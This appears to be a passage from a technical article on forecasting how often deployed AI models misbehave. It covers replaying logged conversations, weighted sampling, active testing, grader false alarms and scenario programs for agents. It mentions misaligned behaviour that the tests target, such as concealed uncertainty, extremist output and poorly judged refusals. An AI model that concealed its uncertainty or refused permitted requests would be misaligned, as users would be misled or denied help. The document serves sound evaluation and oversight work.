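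Outsiders usually can't see a model's full reasoning either. When Sheahan and Carroll withheld it from the grader, the average error in the misalignment categories rose from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. Accuracy fell most for concealed uncertainty, where grading depends on the model's reasoning.

Researchers can also use public data to compare developers. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 WildChat prompts with 15 models from four companies and used GPT-5.4 to flag responses as misaligned. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, a tool from Anthropic that generates artificial conversations to provoke serious misbehaviour. The two methods ranked 53 of the 55 possible pairs of these models in the same order.

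Scores from ordinary chats and deliberate provocation might agree because both measure a general tendency to behave well. Sheahan and Carroll also suggest that common faults, such as made-up facts or poorly judged refusals, could dominate both scores. If so, their agreement would be weak evidence about rare, serious failures. The judge, an OpenAI model, might also be too lenient towards other OpenAI models. A different judge gave nearly the same order, but it too came from OpenAI. In any case, the result is a ranking, and Petri's artificial conversations can't provide a failure rate for deployment.

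Williams and colleagues encourage other developers to check public data against their own logs, since WildChat may predict the behaviour of OpenAI's models better than that of its competitors' models. Developers can also bring in outside reviewers. Transluce, a research organisation, announced in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (November 2026) that its staff would spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations and report on them publicly.

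### Changes in use after release

Old logs can't show how people will use a new model. Suppose that 1% of logged messages ask for a certain kind of task, and that the new model misbehaves on 1 in 1,000 of those messages and on no others. The forecast is 1 in 100,000. If the new model is so good at the task that these requests rise to 5% of messages, the rate after release is 5 in 100,000, even though the replay measured the model's behaviour correctly. A tester who foresaw the change could give those messages more weight, but no weighting can account for uses that don't appear in the logs.

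Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the shift in prompts caused errors of at most a factor of about 2.5, which is reassuring for releases that resemble the previous one. But the comparison covers only two weeks of traffic, starting a week after release, and Williams and colleagues caution that it doesn't show what would happen after a large jump in a model's capabilities. The sample also excludes business customers, software that calls the model directly, and conversations with attached files, where use may change in other ways.

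Using newer logs might help. In the earlier releases, the typical category varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next. Part of this variation may come from changes OpenAI made to the models' instructions after release rather than from changes in how people used them.

A replay also regenerates only one response. The old model wrote the earlier answers in the prefix, and the user's messages respond to those answers. A replay can therefore miss problems that the new model would cause gradually over many turns. In preliminary experiments, however, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts.

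### Failures too rare for a replay

Even with perfect logs and a perfect environment, replay, like plain Monte Carlo, is unlikely to catch very rare failures. OpenAI writes that its experiments can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Even a million replays would probably not produce a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations, so OpenAI still uses other methods for rare and severe failures. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) lists deployment simulation alongside fixed tests, monitoring, and audits that try to provoke misbehaviour.

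Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions could sample risky conversations more often and correct for the oversampling. They add that this would still miss failures that come from a new model's abilities and that no old prefix triggers.

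## Weighted sampling of deployment conversations, and errors by the grader

A developer can oversample risky conversations without knowing how probable any prompt is. The logs are already a sample of real use, so common prompts appear in them more often. The developer only has to choose each logged conversation's chance of entering the test, and can then correct for that choice exactly.

Williams and colleagues propose weighted sampling of deployment conversations for failures too rare for an ordinary replay, but don't work out the details. Of the four papers they cite for it, those by Wu and Hilton, Jones and colleagues, and Angell and colleagues don't sample from logs. The method comes from survey statistics.

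### Dividing by the chance of selection

Suppose there are N logged conversations, and conversation i enters the test with probability πᵢ. Let Fᵢ be 1 if the new model fails after that conversation's prefix and 0 if it doesn't. The estimate is

p̂ = (1/N) Σ Fᵢ/πᵢ

where the sum runs over the selected conversations. Statisticians call this the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. Conversation i adds Fᵢ/πᵢ to the sum with probability πᵢ and nothing otherwise, so it adds Fᵢ on average, and p̂ is unbiased for the share of the N logs that lead to a failure. The factor 1/πᵢ acts as an importance weight, with a target distribution that gives every log the same probability. The support condition is also familiar: πᵢ must be above zero for every conversation that could lead to a failure.

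The estimate describes only these N logs. If 20 of 10 million logs lead to a failure, the failure rate in the traffic they came from is still uncertain by about 22% (one over the square root of 20), even if the developer replays all 10 million.

The image-sharing site Pinterest has used this kind of sampling daily for over a year to measure what share of views goes to posts that break its rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe the system in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*. A safety model gives each post a risk score s, and the chance of drawing a post is proportional to C(s + ε), where C is its number of views and ε is a small constant that allows even posts with a score of zero to be drawn. A language model then grades the sampled posts. The system divides each result by the post's chance of selection and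 also divides by the sum of the weights, so the estimate is self-normalised.

In three policy areas, using the score increased the share of violating posts in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11. Pinterest keeps the rates confidential, but Dobi and colleagues ran a simulation in which about 0.5% of views went to violating posts. Sampling in proportion to the score narrowed the confidence interval by 46%. Sampling in proportion to the score's fourth power raised violating posts to 20% of the sample, but the interval was 2.9 times wider than with the plain score because a few posts with extreme weights dominated the estimate. Making the score much less accurate widened the interval by 63% and caused no noticeable bias.

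### A score that catches 18 of 20 failures

Suppose a developer has 10 million logged conversations, and the new model would fail after exactly 20 of them. A score that takes little compute flags 100,000 of the conversations (1%), including 18 of those 20. The developer replays all the flagged conversations and 100,000 drawn at random from the other 9.9 million. Each flagged conversation has a weight of 1, and each sampled unflagged one has a weight of 99.

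The test finds the 18 flagged failures and has a 98% chance of missing the other two. If it misses both, the estimate is 18 in 10 million, or 1.8 in a million, close to the true rate of 2. In the other 2% of tests, the sample includes an unflagged failure, which counts as 99 failures and raises the estimate to 11.7 in a million or, very rarely, higher. The relative error over many tests is 70%, compared with 157% for 200,000 uniform draws, which have a 67% chance of containing no failures. Even the best split for this example, about 46,000 flagged conversations and 154,000 others, would only reduce the error to 61%.

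Weighted sampling doesn't improve the upper bound. By the rule of three, if 100,000 sampled unflagged conversations contain no failures, the failure rate among all unflagged conversations could still be as high as 3 in 100,000, or about 300 failures. The 95% upper bound on the overall rate is therefore about 3 in 100,000, compared with 1.5 in 100,000 for 200,000 uniform draws with no failures. To match the uniform sample's bound, the developer would have to replay about 225,000 unflagged conversations in addition to the flagged ones.

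The two results differ because the developer doesn't know that the score catches 90% of failures. If the score caught only 18 out of 200, the test would still have a 16% chance of finding no unflagged failure. It would then give the same 1.8 in a million, although the true rate was 20 in a million. The developer could check the score against failures by older models, but a new model may fail after different prefixes.

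### Active testing

Each test's chance of selection can also change during the evaluation. In active testing, a second model predicts where the tested model will go wrong, and each new result can influence which test comes next. According to *Active Testing* (2021), choosing tests in proportion to their true error would give an exact estimate from a single test, as the ideal proposal does in importance sampling. Without a correction, the error estimated from the selected tests is too high.

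The correction gives the test chosen at step m the weight

vₘ = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) · [ 1/((N − m + 1)qₘ) − 1 ]

Here N is the number of available tests, M is the number the tester can run, and qₘ is the probability of picking this test at step m from the N − m + 1 that are left. If all remaining tests are equally likely to be picked, the bracket is zero and the weight is 1. If M is much smaller than N, the weight is close to 1/(Nqₘ), the ordinary importance weight. The estimate is unbiased even though later choices depend on earlier results.

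In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) used this approach to evaluate models with up to 70 billion parameters on tasks such as deciding whether a film review is positive. Estimation errors were typically 25% to 50% smaller than with random selection. They also estimated the remaining error by resampling the weighted results of a single test, which worked well in most of their experiments. For rare failures, this check has the same weakness as the effective sample size, because resampling 18 flagged failures can't reveal failures that weren't flagged.

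These experiments concerned ordinary mistakes. *Needle in a Haystack* (Marchant, 2020) adapted importance sampling to much rarer cases, such as matching records between databases, where there may be only one match per million non-matching pairs. The method had a lower average squared error than earlier methods for the same number of labels.

A tester can also use cheap predictions to adjust the results. Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, replace each measured error ℓ with

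ℓ − λ(ℓ̃ − average of ℓ̃)

where ℓ̃ is the predicted error, available for every test in the pool, and λ is a constant. The subtracted term averages zero over the pool, so the estimate stays unbiased if the tester fixes λ in advance. Estimating λ from the same results introduces a bias that disappears as the sample grows. With the best λ, the variance falls by a share ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the estimate and the correction.

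This adjustment worked well on image classification, but in the example with 20 failures, it would reduce the variance by less than 0.02% with uniform draws. Of the 100,000 flagged conversations, 99,982 are harmless, so the correlation between flags and failures is only about 0.013. The score is far more useful for deciding which conversations to replay.

### Weighting prompts and answers together

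If the model's answers vary, a failure can be rare because few prefixes lead to it, because the model seldom gives the harmful answer, or both. The developer can oversample at both stages: select conversation i with probability πᵢ, then have an altered copy of the model write k answers to it, as Angell and colleagues do for single prompts. The estimate becomes

p̂ = (1/N) Σᵢ (1/πᵢ) · (1/k) Σⱼ w(yᵢⱼ)Fᵢⱼ

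where w(y) is the answer's importance weight. For each selected conversation, the inner average is an unbiased estimate of q(xᵢ), the original's chance of failing after that prefix. Dividing by πᵢ then corrects for the selection as before, so the whole estimate is unbiased for the average of q over the logs. In the earlier example of an altered model, a harmful answer had a weight of 0.002. After an unflagged prefix with a weight of 99, it would count as about 0.2 failures.

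If the developer selects each conversation independently, the variance is

(1/N²) Σᵢ [ q(xᵢ)²(1 − πᵢ)/πᵢ + Vᵢ/(kπᵢ) ]

with the sum over all N logs and Vᵢ for the variance of a single weighted answer to prefix i. More answers per conversation reduce only the second term. Angell and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers per request, which would mean 200 million answers for 200,000 conversations. A developer could use far fewer, because the estimate is unbiased even with one answer per conversation.

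The proof requires that the altered copy can write every failing answer and that the developer doesn't let the number of answers depend on the results. If the developer sampled plain answers until the first failure and then divided one by the number of answers, the estimate for a prefix with a 1% failure probability would average 4.7%. Discarding conversations whose estimate is zero also makes the result too high on average.

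Poor coverage at either stage will usually make the estimate too low. Neither Williams and colleagues nor Angell and colleagues have tested the two kinds of weight together.

### False alarms at low failure rates

So far the grader has been perfect. Let r be the share of real failures that it recognises, and let f be its false-alarm rate, the share of harmless responses that it counts as failures. The measured rate then converges on

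m = rp + f(1 − p)

If the true rate p is one in a million and the grader's false-alarm rate is 1 in 10,000, the measured rate is about 100 in a million, whether the grader detects every real failure or none. Missed failures can at most reduce the estimate to zero, but false alarms can inflate it without limit relative to the true rate.

In the example with 10 million logs, this grader would raise about 20 false alarms in 200,000 replays, half of them in unflagged conversations. After weighting, those ten would count as 990 failures, while the real failures would count as 18, and the estimate would be about 102 in a million. Uniform sampling would have almost the same bias, but the weights make each false alarm in an unflagged conversation distort the estimate far more. A single one adds 9.9 in a million, five times the true failure rate. Even a grader with a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000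 would have a 63% chance of raising at least one such false alarm.

Berrada and colleagues had a similar problem with wrong labels. On the film reviews, active testing did badly when a 70-billion-parameter model guided its own evaluation. Of the 45 reviews on which the tested model seemed most wrong, 75% had incorrect labels, and filtering out such reviews solved the problem. Active testing probably did badly because the model rated these reviews as easy and rarely selected them, so they had large weights when they were selected.

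The remedy that takes the least work is for people to check every alarm, which in the example means reading only about 38 responses. Pinterest does something similar when its measured rate jumps, by sending experts the violations that most influence the estimate.

Checking the grader's alarms doesn't recover the failures it missed. If the grader detects only half of all failures, the estimate is half of what it should be, and correcting for this raises the 95% upper bound from 3 in 100,000 to 6 in 100,000. In one of Pinterest's policy areas, the recall of individual language models ranged from 14 percentage points below that of a single human reviewer to 4 points above it. Human reviewers also make mistakes, and a majority vote of three agreed with expert labels noticeably better than one reviewer did.

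### The standard correction and its uncertainty

When there are too many alarms to check, the tester can solve the equation for p:

p̂ = (m − f)/(r − f)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) applies it to failure rates measured by a model grader. It assumes that r is larger than f, which means the grader does better than random guessing. The tester estimates r and f from a calibration set of responses that people have also labelled.

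Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, include the uncertainty from both the test and the calibration set. For a failure rate, their approximate variance is

[ m(1 − m)/n + (1 − p)² f(1 − f)/n₀ + p² r(1 − r)/n₁ ] / (r − f)²

where n is the number of graded responses, and n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of harmless and failing responses in the calibration set. The formula requires the test and calibration samples to be independent, a condition that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also states. For a weighted test, Dobi and colleagues replace the first term with the variance of the weighted estimate.

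The correction is practical when the event is common. In one example from Lee and colleagues, the grader marks 30% of responses as positive, and about 200 calibration labels are enough for an interval less than 10 percentage points wide. They suggest starting with a small pilot to decide how many labels of each kind to collect.

For rare failures, most of the error in the corrected estimate comes from uncertainty in f. If the true rate is one in a million and f is 1 in 10,000, people would have to label about 10 billion harmless responses to estimate the true rate with a relative error of 10%, and 100 million even for a relative error of 100%. With fewer labels, the corrected estimate will often be negative, and replacing negative values with zero makes it too high on average. The correction therefore can't replace a grader whose false-alarm rate is well below the failure rate, or checking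 the alarms by hand.

The calibration set also has to match the test. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) compared two models on benchmark questions and had other models grade their answers. On biology questions, one grader's r − f was 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3 and 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5, and the other grader showed a similar gap. When both models shared one calibration, a comparison favoured the wrong model with high confidence. A developer who calibrates a grader on the old model's responses and then uses it on the new model's responses risks the same error.

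Weighted sampling adds another source of mismatch, because graders may make more mistakes in risky conversations than in ordinary ones. The correction should use the average f over harmless responses as they occur in real use. Dobi and colleagues therefore draw part of their calibration set with the same selection probabilities as the test and weight it the same way. They normally report uncorrected rates, and apply the correction once f reaches about a tenth of the measured rate.

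OpenAI's replay study doesn't show how accurate its graders were. Williams and colleagues applied the same graders to the forecasts and to real traffic, so the forecast and observed failure rates could agree even if most of the flagged responses were false alarms. However, the extremism grader counted about 0.9 in 100,000 of GPT-5.2's real responses as failures, so its false-alarm rate on that traffic can't have been much higher. That would be low enough to measure a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, but it could be about nine times a failure rate of one in a million.

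### A scenario program for AI agents

Logs contain only situations that have already occurred. A scenario program for AI agents could also generate new ones, such as a fault in a tool that no customer has used yet. The tester would first have to decide what varies from run to run. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) lists users, intents, languages, histories, contexts, retrieved documents and serving conditions, and notes that their distribution changes over time. For self-driving cars, the corresponding list includes routes, weather, traffic and driver behaviour.

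Engineers call such a distribution an operational profile. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) defines a model's reliability as the probability that it completes its next n tasks without failure when those tasks are drawn from this profile. The profile is hard to obtain.

In an invented notation, part of a program for a coding agent could read:

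```
task  = choose({routine: 0.97, database_change: 0.03})
fault = choose({none: 0.98, tool_error: 0.02})

start = logged_prefix(task)
user  = SimulatedUser(start)
tools = SimulatedTools(start, fault)
```

If the proposal changes only the first two lines, all other probabilities cancel from the importance weight, including those of every word the simulated user and tools produce. Under the target, a database change with a tool error has probability 0.03 × 0.02 = 0.0006. If the proposal chooses each half the time, this combination has probability 0.25, so its weight is 0.0006 / 0.25 = 0.0024.

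The frequencies 0.03 and 0.02 have to come from logs. Measuring how often a database change and a tool error occur together to within 10% takes about 100 examples, or roughly 170,000 logged tasks. Whatever identifies these events in the logs will also make mistakes, as a grader does. The program above assumes that tool errors are equally common in all tasks. If they were three times as common in tasks with database changes, the program would generate the combination only a third as often as it occurs.

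The simulated users and tools are another source of error. OpenAI's tool simulator could use the record of the original run, but a newly invented task has no such record. Driving is easier in this respect because Scenic comes with road networks and driver behaviours, as Chang and colleagues describe.

Existing scenario generators for agents don't try to match how often situations occur in real use. In *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026), a language model writes templates that specify the user's goal, the starting and final states, the expected tool calls and the success criteria. It then fills them with invented customers, some efficient and others frustrated or vague. This produced 1,800 candidate scenarios. The researchers kept the 500 best-rated ones for which another model, GPT-5.5, could successfully generate the conversation.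 This filtering is a sensible way to remove broken tests, but it may also remove situations in which agents tend to fail.

In *Agent Seer*, Karumuri and Vemula (2026) generate scenarios from the technical specification of an agent's tools, without examples or access to the tools. They tested this on seven specifications and measured whether the tool calls were correct and the conversations coherent. For small and medium-sized sets of tools, the scenarios covered every tool. But a specification contains no information about how often people use each tool.

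Neither generator yields a calibrated failure rate, and no published scenario program for AI agents appears to do so. A developer with deployment logs could test one by running the current model through it and comparing the resulting failure rate with the rate in real traffic.

A less ambitious program could leave the logged conversations unchanged and vary only the faults. If tool errors occur in 2% of real runs and the tester introduces them in half of the replays, runs with an error get a weight of 0.04 and the others get 1.96. The tester then needs to know only how often tool errors occur after each kind of prefix and what they look like.
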